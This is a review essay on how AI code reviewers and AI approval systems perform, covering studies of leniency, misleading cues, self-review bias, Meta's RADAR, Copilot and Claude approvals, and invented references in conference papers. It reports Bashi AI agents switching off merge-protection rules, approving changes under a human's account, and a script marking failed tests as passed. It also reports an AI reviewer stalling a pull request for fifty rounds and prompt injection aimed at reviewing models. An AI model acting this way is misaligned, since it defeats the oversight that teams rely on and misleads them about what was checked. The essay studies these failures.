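The thresholds are not strictly comparable, because false acceptances depend on how well hidden the bugs are. Shen and colleagues chose wrong patches that had already passed one set of tests. For 32 of the 55 patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so some of these acceptances may be reasonable. The rate of false rejections doesn't depend on the bugs, however, and in Shen and colleagues' study it was far below any rate that Jin and Chen measured without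 their filter. This may be partly because the prompt instructed reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

More effort reduced false acceptances. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, while Haiku accepted 78% and 51%. Most rejections named the defect that the stricter tests had exposed, and higher effort produced more of these rejections, so the reviewers don't seem to have merely raised their threshold for accepting a patch.

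Even a lenient reviewer can be of some use. By Shen and colleagues' count, about 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. At the average error rates above, an AI reviewer would cut the share of wrong patches among those accepted to about 11%, at the cost of rejecting one correct patch in eleven. (Shen's company makes a tool that relies on this kind of review.)

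Jin and Chen's results are therefore good evidence that LLMs have no fixed tendency to approve changes, but they don't reliably predict the errors LLMs will make on real pull requests.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A reviewer can also reject a bad change without noticing what is wrong with it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the verdict–diagnosis gap. It counts a rejection as properly justified only if the review identifies the flaw that makes the change unsafe and supports the finding with evidence from the code.

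In one case, a change let users of one project reach another project's data because existing code did not check who owned it. A reviewer blocked the change over an unrelated problem with how a page displayed secrets. If the author fixed only that problem, the serious flaw would remain and the change might pass the next review.

The team tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 pull requests with known security flaws. They counted a pull request as blocked if CodeRabbit reported a security problem it rated critical or major.

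| Pull requests | Number | Blocked | Real flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code is present | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| A necessary check is missing | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| All | 31 | 24 | 16 |

CodeRabbit blocked 77% of the flawed changes but identified the flaw in only 52%. A third of those blocks (8 of 24) were for the wrong reason, rising to two thirds where the flaw was a missing check. CodeRabbit found none of the seven flaws that required looking beyond the files the change touched.

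These proportions may not hold for ordinary pull requests. The team's own system, PRGuard, had found twelve of the 31 flaws in production code, and nine of those twelve were missing checks. CodeRabbit blocked ten of the twelve and named the real flaw in four. It blocked none of the six repaired changes the team also tested. This is only weak evidence that it rarely blocks sound changes, because a reviewer that wrongly blocked a third of them would still pass six in a row about 9% of the time.

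Access to more code doesn't necessarily help AI reviewers find the flaws they miss. In a small test, the team let OpenAI's Codex search the whole project for three flaws that could be found only by comparing the change with similar code elsewhere. Codex blocked the change in four of six runs but never identified the flaw.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, where a reviewer identifies a flaw but still lets the change through. This is leniency in the strict sense. PRGuard, using GPT-5.5, identified the flaw in all 37 pull requests that had removed a security protection, but blocked only 26 of them. It blocks a change only when a second stage confirms the flaw from the code, so requiring more proof made it more lenient.

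A reviewer may also recognise a bug's effect but not its cause. In Jin and Chen's study, when GPT-4o correctly rejected faulty HumanEval functions, its explanation matched the symptom 98% of the time but the type of bug only 59% of the time.

### Author labels, instructions and earlier results

Code review tools often show the model other information alongside the code, such as the author's name or the result of an earlier scan. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how such information changes verdicts on identical code. The study gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their repaired versions, and varied only the accompanying text.

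One pair of prompts attributed the code either to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. Another mentioned either the harm of false alarms or the danger of missing a flaw. A third included a claim that an automated analysis had marked the code "safe" or "vulnerable". For four of the models, the table shows how many percentage points higher the rate of flagging code was under the alarming version than under the reassuring one. The first figure in each cell is for vulnerable functions and the second is for repaired ones.

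| Model | Author | Stated stakes | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -1 / -2 | 14 / 19 | 28 / 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | -4 / -6 | 21 / 22 | -9 / -11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 / 3 | 20 / 21 | 4 / 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18 / 18 | 35 / 37 | 41 / 45 |

The author's status strongly affected the five open models but had little effect on the three commercial ones. Shahriar and colleagues argue that Claude's near-zero result combines two opposite effects, because its verdict changed in one direction on 12 vulnerable functions and in the other on 15. Random variation between runs seems a simpler explanation.

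The stakes stated in the prompt affected every model. Mentioning that false alarms delay development reduced detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while mentioning a security breach made almost no difference. A team that adds a line about avoiding needless delays to its review instructions may therefore get a much more lenient reviewer.

The wording of the task also mattered. Compared with the neutral prompt, asking models to identify violations of secure coding guidelines raised the share of vulnerabilities they found by 16 percentage points, while asking them to verify that the code followed the same guidelines lowered it slightly.

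All three kinds of cue moved the threshold. Across the models and prompts, each extra point of detection came with 0.99 extra points of false alarms. When a cue made GPT-5.2 flag nine vulnerable functions it had previously called safe, the model correctly identified the flaw in only two, another example of the verdict–diagnosis gap.

The evidence that cues don't affect how well models tell vulnerable code from safe code is weaker than it looks, because these models could barely tell them apart to begin with. Between 49% and 55% of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, and guessing would give 50%. Anything that makes such a model flag more vulnerable functions will also make it flag more safe ones. A cue might do more harm, or more good, to a reviewer that can tell the two apart.

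People who submit code can also exploit this sensitivity to influence an AI reviewer deliberately.

### Trust in a static-analysis tool

A static-analysis tool checks code for problems without running it, and many systems pass its findings to an LLM. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when those findings are wrong. In notes to the model, they falsely claimed either that a vulnerable function contained the necessary safety check or that a repaired function lacked it. They compared the model's verdicts with those it gave when it received true notes about the same operations.

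False assurances made several models miss more real flaws. Detection fell from 75% to 64% for DeepSeek's chat model, and by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. DeepSeek's chat model cleared more of the repaired functions, up from 67% to 79%, apparently because the warning prompted it to look for the check, which it then found.

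Liu and Gao confirmed on seven models they had not used before that false assurances moved verdicts towards the note's claim more than false alarms did, by 16 percentage points. A simple change of threshold doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have made models follow both kinds of false note equally.

A false assurance of this kind can be attached only to faulty code, so it makes faulty and sound functions harder to tell apart. For DeepSeek's chat model, d' falls from about 1.1 to 0.8 when it is calculated from the detection rate under false assurances and the results for correctly described repaired functions. These results probably differ from Shahriar and colleagues' because the cues differ. A model can compare a claim about a particular line with the code, but a label such as "safe" gives it nothing specific to check.

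The models often failed to make that comparison. During reviews, DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The model could therefore usually detect false assurances, but it tended not to check for them while reviewing.

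Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims seemed to help at first, raising detection by 18 points, but the gain shrank to 8 points on new functions and was no longer significant. A separate step that checked the claims and showed the reviewer the refuted ones did better, raising detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs of functions. A second model, Qwen-plus, gained only 6 points, which could be chance.

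True notes improved accuracy by only about 2 points. The tests used invented notes and isolated functions, so they don't show how often a real tool would mislead a reviewer, but they suggest that a tool's assurances need more checking than its warnings.

### Models that review their own code

AI now writes much of the code that AI reviews, so a model may judge its own work. The best evidence that this causes leniency comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, which wrote or received code and then rated it in either the same conversation or a new one.

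Models rated their own work more favourably in the conversation where they had produced it. The inflation was greatest for incorrect code, so the ratings also became worse at separating working patches from failing ones. The AUC was a near-perfect 0.99 in a new conversation, but fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

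An AUC of 0.99 is far better than Shen and colleagues' reviewers achieved, so the failing patches were probably easy to recognise. The effect on subtler bugs could be larger or smaller. Letting the model reason at greater length did not reliably help.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was also weaker when the researchers presented another model's code as the reviewer's own. The obvious remedy is to review the code in a new conversation, even if the same model wrote it.

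It is harder to establish whether models favour their own code in a fresh conversation. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Style, Not Self* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a model's choices with those of other judges. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's on 75% of MBPP tasks, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's on 63% and 64%. The remaining preference disappeared when the researchers standardised the code's surface style. DeepSeek, whose code is terse, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

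A second model isn't always a better reviewer either. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed their own code and each other's, and each review led to a revised version of the code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
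| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Claude fixed few of its own failures, but GPT-5.5 fixed no more of them, so the remaining failures were probably hard to find or repair, not overlooked because Claude was lenient towards itself. GPT-5.5's reviews did more harm than good, because they led to changes in code that already worked. A team that judged reviewers only by the bugs they fixed would miss this harm from overcorrection.

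### When several reviewers make the same mistake

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found some benefit from having different AI models review the same work. In a set of code and documents, one review by the model that had produced the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the two models together still found fewer errors than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

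The danger is greatest when all the reviewers agree. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AI agents reported a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the program responded to altered ones. Agarwal writes that more than 80 agents endorsed the finding, though that seems to be the number of agents in the whole search. Ten agents assigned to review it, including a senior arbiter, all confirmed it.

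Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist. The program gave the same response in the two cases that an attacker would need to tell apart. The reviewers had all assumed that correctly formatted data would yield the real encryption key, but this is not true of altered messages.

If ten reviewers made independent mistakes and each was wrong half the time, they would all be wrong about once in a thousand cases. But Agarwal's reviewers shared a false belief, so adding more of them increased confidence without adding evidence. They were too strict, because they judged sound code to be faulty.

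The same search method also led agents to be too lenient. They unanimously dismissed a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they thought triggering it would take an impractically large file. Agarwal had another agent look for a smaller file that would trigger it, and it found one. These are two cases from one person's project, so they show that unanimous errors happen but not how often.

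Changing the voting rule can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Agarwal cites work by Jain and colleagues in which LLM judges approved 96% of good outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of bad ones. In that work, letting a minority veto approval worked better than combining the votes of 14 models. A veto would make matters worse if reviewers tend to report flaws that don't exist, because it would take fewer mistaken reviewers to block a sound change. After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal required an actual test of the program before reporting a security flaw, no matter how many agents agreed on it.

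## AI approval in working software teams

Some companies now let an AI approve code changes in place of a colleague. They have no correct verdicts to check the AI's against, so they judge it by what happens after approval, mainly by counting reverts, where developers undo a change, and production incidents, where a change causes a failure in the running service. Both counts depend on which changes the company lets the AI approve as well as on how carefully the AI reviews them.

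### How Meta's RADAR lands a change

The largest published case is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. Meta built it because its developers were producing more code than their colleagues could read. Within a year, changes per developer rose 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

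RADAR first sorts changes by author, because the conditions a change must meet depend on its author. Many changes come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit across a lot of code. Others come from RACER, Meta's coding agent, which follows saved instructions called runbooks. The table shows the usual conditions, which each part of the company can adjust.

| Author | Conditions for entry | Risk score required | LLM reads each change |
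|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | People have approved the codemod | None | No |
| Codemod that uses an LLM | People have approved its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook | No incidents in 60 days, few reverts or rejections, a daily limit | Safest 50% for trusted runbooks, 20% for others | Yes |
| Person | A suitable role, a place in an on-call rotation, no blocked files | Safest 5% | Yes |

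RADAR also excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law and anything that needs an additional review.

The risk score comes from a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. If the score is low enough, an LLM checks the code for safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for risk signals, such as logic errors, security flaws and large structural changes. The LLM accepts a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no risk signal. The change must also pass deterministic, rule-based checks.

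At Meta, a bot's change then merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If a human author's change passes the first stage, the author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it later. A change that also passes a stricter second stage can skip the later review. Changes that fail at any point go to a human reviewer.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720. It was approving 60.31% of eligible changes, leaving about 40% unapproved. The changes it landed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate.

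Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that human-reviewed changes take several times as long to close.

### What the incident ratios measure

RADAR handles only changes that Meta already expects to be safe, so an incident rate one-fiftieth of the usual rate doesn't prove that it reviews carefully. Adams and colleagues say, as an example, that the risk score can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes.

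Suppose developers make 10,000 changes, ten of which cause incidents. Six of the ten are among the 1,000 flagged changes, a rate of 0.6%. The other four are among the 9,000 unflagged changes, a rate of about 0.044%. Even before any review, the flagged changes are therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause incidents as the rest.

RADAR's thresholds are much stricter than this, so the gap could be larger. The two bell curves used earlier for sound and weak papers can give a rough estimate when applied to harmless and harmful changes. A score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the harmful ones has a d' of about 1.5. The table shows what such a score would achieve at the thresholds Meta uses.

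| Changes allowed through | Share of all incidents they cause | Incident rate of the remaining changes, relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Safest 50% | 6% | 15 times as high |
| Safest 20% | 0.9% | 28 times as high |
| Safest 5% | 0.07% | 71 times as high |

The score alone could therefore produce much of the fiftyfold difference, or all of it if most changes had to meet the strictest thresholds. The score's real effect is probably smaller than the table suggests, because many safe changes never enter RADAR and so improve the comparison group's record. But Meta's other conditions also select for safe changes. A runbook that causes an incident is removed, and many of the changes are routine clean-ups that would rarely break anything.

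The difference between the two ratios fits this explanation. Meta trained the score mainly to predict incidents, and these changes have a far lower incident rate than other changes, but their revert rate is only three times lower. An excellent reviewer might produce the same pattern, but so would a good filter followed by a mediocre reviewer.

The published rates are also calculated over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it did not land. If every revert and incident came from the 331,720 changes it landed, the rates for those changes would be about 1.6 times as high as the published ones. Assuming the comparison rates count only landed changes, RADAR's revert rate would then be just over half the usual rate, and its incident rate about one thirty-first.

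Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses in their evidence. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and the rules changed during the rollout. Developers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, or revert a change as a precaution. When several changes land together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure. The results come from a single company, which has extensive automated testing and gradual releases and has not published the underlying data.

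Meta relaxed its risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that this did not reduce safety. But the paper gives one revert ratio and one incident ratio for all 535,000 changes, not separate figures for before and after the threshold changed. The extra changes could have been several times as risky as the earlier ones without this being visible in the combined ratios.

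Meta may already have the data for a better test. One of its organisations has in effect switched off the risk score for bots and relies on the LLM's review. If incidents there stayed rare for similar kinds of change, that would be much better evidence about the reviewer than the company-wide ratio. Meta could also send a random sample of approved changes to experienced engineers who don't know the changes were approved, and count the serious faults they find. Checking a sample of rejected changes would show how much sound work RADAR delays.

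The confidence cut-off of 8 out of 10 needs the same kind of checking whenever Meta changes the LLM. Guo's tests on conference papers showed how much verdicts can change between successive Claude versions in a few months, and a fixed cut-off could likewise become stricter or more lenient.

### What Copilot may approve

Other companies can now buy a version of this. Since 1 September 2026, GitHub has let Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires. The option is off by default, but an administrator can turn it on for an organisation or a single project. An enterprise's administrators can keep it off across all its organisations or let each one decide. If the author adds code after Copilot approves a change, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a human colleague's, and the author can ask Copilot to review the change again.

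Copilot has no equivalent of Meta's risk score in these rules. Administrators can limit Copilot to certain file paths, such as those for documentation, but a file's path is only a rough guide to how risky a change is. A long change to an internal tool may do less harm than a one-line change to a configuration file, which can take down a service.

GitHub's published figures concern Copilot's comments. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) reports that using several agents for its cheapest reviews raised the number of comments developers acted on by 47% for high-severity findings and 11% for low-severity ones. In November, GitHub added a page where each project can track what happens to Copilot's comments. Neither the figures nor the page measures how often Copilot approves faulty code. A reviewer could make more useful comments and still approve the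 same bad changes. In benchmarks, tools with mostly useful comments missed most known defects. Pipeline Mag's *GitHub Copilot Can Approve Pull Requests, Then Close Its Own Comments* (2026), an AI-generated article, noted in mid-September that GitHub had published no accuracy data for approvals.

Outside researchers could collect such data from public projects. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, even where Copilot's approval doesn't count. Researchers could compare these assessments with human reviewers' decisions and with later reverts and bug fixes. Some reviewers will have followed Copilot's assessment, which would make it look more accurate than it is. But the number of changes that Copilot rated ready and in which a person then found a serious bug would still give a minimum for its false acceptances.

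### What Claude may approve and merge

Anthropic went further in November with three agents that together take a pull request from review to approval (*Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). Code Review looks for bugs and posts its findings. PR Steward fixes failed tests, merge conflicts and problems reviewers have raised, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals decides who still has to sign off and can submit an approval itself.

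Developers can also type /ship to have Claude open a pull request, review it and deal with the feedback. According to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026), the developer's permissions and the project's rules determine whether the change can then merge.

Claude Approvals follows a policy file that the team writes. Each rule covers certain files and sets how many people must approve a change to them and whether Claude may approve, comment or block. A rule can depend on facts, such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's assessment, such as how risky the change is. If several rules apply, the strictest one takes precedence.

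Under a permissive policy, a change can merge when only its author has looked at it. *Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, lists several ways this can happen. The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires one person may not require a colleague. If a rule requires no people, a bot's pull request can merge without anyone seeing it. Claude can also approve code that no AI has reviewed, because a rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a review by itself.

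An approval under that last kind of rule shows only that the change met the policy, not that a reviewer judged it acceptable. Anyone comparing "AI-approved" changes with others will need to separate approvals that followed a review from those that didn't. Meta's figures, for example, should separate out codemods that skip the LLM.

The engineer Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, thinks the idea is sound but objects to Anthropic's first starter policy, which lets a change merge with only its author's involvement once Claude's review has passed. The product always requires a person for changes to a short list of files, including the policy itself, but the list leaves out files that instruct coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md. An author could therefore change how the team's agents behave without a colleague seeing it.

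Mawer also cites Anthropic's own warning that the author's text can sway a model's assessment of risk and so reduce the review a change gets. That fits Shahriar and colleagues' finding that labels and instructions can change a model's verdict on identical code. Mawer recommends letting a model's answer add human reviewers but never remove them. A serious bug may merge if the model wrongly rates a change as routine, while an unnecessary review takes a colleague only a few minutes.

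This is a sensible rule for important code, but it loses much of the time that AI approval is meant to save. A team would need to identify routine changes from facts such as the files involved, which would miss many harmless ones. Most customers can gather evidence before choosing by starting, as Anthropic recommends, in a mode that shows what the policy would decide without enforcing it. A team could use this mode for a month and check whether colleagues found serious faults in changes that Claude would have approved.

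### Anthropic's own record

Anthropic's best evidence comes from the team that develops Claude Code, its coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process. Claude writes about 90% of the code. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change in a fresh conversation. More agents then look for bugs and vote on each other's findings, and a separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

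A model then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some files always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It treats reverts and incidents as a limit because it sees no point in saving reviewers' time if people spend it repairing bad code.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, because a much more lenient process should have raised that share. The total number of failures may still have risen. For example, if a team went from 1,000 merges with 5% reverted to 2,000 with 3% reverted, its reverts would rise from 50 to 60.

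The improvement may also have causes other than better reviewing. The models that wrote the code may have improved, or more of the changes may have been trivial. The team also releases new code behind flags, which are switches that can turn a feature off without removing its code. Switching off a faulty feature may not count as a revert, so a team that relies more on flags could report fewer reverts with the same number of faults. Wang says the team invested heavily in making mistakes easy to undo, which may matter as much to users as the review itself.

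The same process can be too strict, because an AI reviewer that keeps finding something to comment on can hold up a good change indefinitely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

Others worry that every reviewer in the process is Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) looked up 51 cases in which a second model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model reported a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). These are one person's logs, and people tend to ask for a second opinion when they already have doubts, so the rate for ordinary changes is probably far lower. Still, 29 is too many to dismiss if most of the bugs were real. A team could run the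 same check on a random sample of its merged changes, but someone would need to confirm the bugs, since a second model can also object to code that works.

### AI approvals under a person's name

Meta, GitHub and Anthropic label an AI's approval as coming from an AI. But an AI can also approve code through a person's account, and then the record doesn't show that an AI did it. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied this at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers, where Manji is the technical lead. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that someone other than the code's author had approved every change.

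From 3 October to 16 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main version of the program (not counting those from an automatic updating tool). Every change had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Over a slightly longer period, an agent submitted all 86 of that account's pull request approvals.

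Manji identified the agents' role by comparing GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. Sometimes Manji made the decision and an agent passed it on, and sometimes Manji left the decision to an agent that had reviewed the code. Nobody recorded who made each decision, and the transcripts don't show it either.

We can't tell from one small company how often agents approve code under a person's name, but agents at many companies can act through their users' accounts. Any comparison between AI-approved and human-approved code may therefore count some AI approvals as human. If AI approvals are worse, this would make human approvals look worse too and hide part of the difference. Researchers had the same problem at ICML, where many reviewers who were barred from using LLMs appear to have used one anyway.

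Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* recommends requiring approval from designated human code owners, since GitHub may count a bot's approval towards a rule that only requires a set number of approvals. It also advises keeping the owners' login details away from agents. This second step is necessary because, as Bashi AI's experience shows, an agent that can use an owner's account can satisfy a rule that requires a human owner's approval.

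### What happens to human review

Companies give AI more authority partly because human review is already under strain. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The developers reached the target after ten months. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, and AI tools reviewed more of them than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

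The share of reverted changes stayed flat, as did later fixes. AI review may have made up for the lost human attention, or human reviewers may not have caught many serious bugs in the first place. Some of the damage may also take longer to appear, such as code that works but is hard to maintain. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that less human review quickly leads to many failures.

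Human review comments have also declined outside that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured comments by human reviewers per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate for pull requests that showed signs of AI use was 36% of its level in early 2024. For other pull requests it was 46%, though some of those may also contain undetected AI-written code. Reviewers may be commenting less because the code is cleaner or because they are short of time.

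An AI reviewer that only comments may add to the workload of maintainers, the people who look after a project. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and about 10% more pull requests. Human-written pull requests also merged sooner if Copilot had reviewed them. Copilot may have helped authors fix problems early, or maintainers may have relied on its review and looked less carefully themselves, which would mean an AI can make a team more lenient even if it only comments.

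Some evidence points the other way. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied 718 firms that adopted coding agents. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), another AI-generated article, the firms wrote about 30% more lines of code but did not complete significantly more tasks. Reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, even though the pull requests were no larger.

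Reviewers at these firms therefore don't seem to have become more lenient. The extra requests most likely came from worse first drafts, though some firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages. A lenient AI reviewer would be particularly harmful here, because it would pass the weak drafts that people are sending back. An AI reviewer that was good at finding faults could save everyone time by returning those drafts before a colleague had to read them.

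### Failures after an AI's approval

Changes that RADAR reviewed have caused production incidents, though rarely. In a footnote, Adams and colleagues report that experts examined all of these incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. The paper does not describe the faults or explain how the experts decided. Their conclusion is plausible, because human reviewers miss many bugs, but they were judging their own company's system in hindsight. Even if a person would have missed the faults, a stronger AI reviewer might have caught some of them.

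The failures at Bashi AI had more to do with the controls around the review. Agents switched off the rules that protect the main version of the program to merge particular changes. A merge script recorded failed tests as passed. An agent also merged a series of dependent pull requests in under a minute through branches (working copies of the code) that the rules didn't cover. Of the 332 merges made after the team began working under the approval rule, 24 lacked either a valid approval or a passed test at the time. Once the rules stayed on, every merge into the main version met both conditions.

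None of these failures required a lenient reviewer. Even if an AI judged every change perfectly, a faulty one could still get through if an agent could turn off the rule that blocks it. Manji recommends keeping agents' login details separate from the controls that apply to them, and checking the records independently rather than trusting that the rules worked.

Attributing a particular failure to an AI's approval is harder. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces weeks of complaints about worse answers to three changes in its products: a new default for how much the model reasoned, a caching improvement that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy. Harmful changes like these can go unnoticed for some time, which makes early revert figures look better than they should. But they count against AI approval only if an AI's sign-off let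 them through. The first and third were also decisions about how the product should behave, and any review that looks only for bugs may pass code that correctly carries out a bad decision.

A useful incident report would therefore record who or what approved the change, what the reviewer found, and whether a rule or a person could have blocked the change. Without this information, critics can blame AI approval for any failure at a company that uses it, and the company can attribute the failure to something else.

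AI approval also gives attackers a new target. Someone who submits a pull request can hide instructions to the reviewing model in a comment or other text in the code, a technique called prompt injection. If only the model's approval is required, a successful attack puts the attacker's code into the program. The same attack may also work on a second reviewer built on the same model.

### The case for ending human review

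In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) draws on existing research, with no new data, to argue that teams should stop requiring people to review most changes. Code review is supposed to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of what is changing. Monperrus thinks AI agents can now do all of this more cheaply. They can read the whole project, run the tests and propose a fix, whereas studies at Microsoft found that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements.

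Monperrus also thinks it is a mistake to have AI write the code and people approve it. Reviewers can't properly examine so much plausible-looking code, so they approve it when it looks right and the tests pass. Their approval gives a false sense of security, and the queue of waiting changes still grows. Developers at large companies already spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on reviews, which has to be weighed against the few extra defects the reviews find.

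The argument about rubber-stamping is the most convincing part, and the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted support it. But even if people no longer check the code properly, it doesn't follow that an AI does. The AI reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study accepted most of the faulty patches, all of which had passed the original tests, so a team would have depended on its reviewer to catch them.

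Some of the other claims are too strong. Monperrus calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but a thorough review by Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes in Yang and colleagues' tests, and Copilot has given different results on the same code. The paper's evidence of agents' ability also relies on benchmarks in which they write code, but a model can be better at writing a fix than at noticing that someone else's fix is incomplete.

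In response to the objection that one model may miss a defect, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent models to agree before a change is approved. This should reduce false acceptances, but the models may make the same mistake, as the agents in Agarwal's project did when they unanimously dismissed a real flaw. For security, Monperrus suggests specialised models and admits that nobody has fully solved prompt injection. Monperrus also addresses the objection that only people can judge a program's long-term design or ethical consequences, arguing that teams should settle these matters in design documents and planning because reviewers of individual changes seldom consider them.

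That answer is reasonable for design but less so for shared knowledge. An AI-written summary can describe what changed, but colleagues may not read it, whereas a reviewer at least has a reason to look at the code. Adams and colleagues think the loss is small at Meta for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review. They expect this could change as RADAR handles more changes.

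Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. Meta and the Claude Code team already do something close to this, so the disagreement is about how many changes count as routine and who decides. RADAR is good evidence that a company can land hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes this way with few incidents, but much weaker evidence that the approach would work for the "vast majority" of changes Monperrus has in mind, including new features and bug fixes.

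Meta could test the wider claim by randomly adding a human reviewer to some of the changes that RADAR would otherwise land alone. It would count the serious faults those reviewers found and compare later reverts and incidents between the two groups. RADAR handles up to 25,000 reviews a day, enough for even fairly rare faults to show up. Meta could then relax the risk threshold in steps and repeat the comparison at each step to find where human review begins to catch faults that the AI lets through.

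## What passes review in science, and how institutions respond

A software team can count the changes it later had to undo, but conferences have no similar count of the weak papers they accepted, because a paper may go untested for years after publication. Most documented cases of flawed papers passing review therefore involve references to papers that don't exist, which a program can check for. LLMs sometimes make up references when they help write a paper.

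### Invented references at three conferences

GPTZero ran its reference checker on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions while the conference was still reviewing papers. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues) reports that 50 of them had at least one invented or badly wrong reference, which a person confirmed. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and most had missed the problem. Some references matched nothing. Others pointed to a real paper but listed the wrong authors, such as a reference to a well-known benchmark paper that had the first three authors right and the other seven wrong.

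Esau and colleagues warn that some of these papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10 and would almost certainly have been published. Two of the 50 had that average, and two more averaged 6. Although the reviewers missed the references, they gave most of the papers average ratings below 4, which is lower than the typical ICLR 2026 paper received.

One submission in six is also too high a rate for the whole conference, unless many of the affected papers were withdrawn or otherwise removed. ICLR later ran its own check and rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, but it rejected only 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) without full review, for all reasons combined. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, which may account for some of the difference, or GPTZero's 300 papers may not have been typical.

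The NeurIPS case is more serious because the papers had been accepted. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers and found 100 invented references in about 50 of them. One reference names its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another has "Firstname Lastname". According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the affected papers were about 1% of the 5,290 that NeurIPS accepted.

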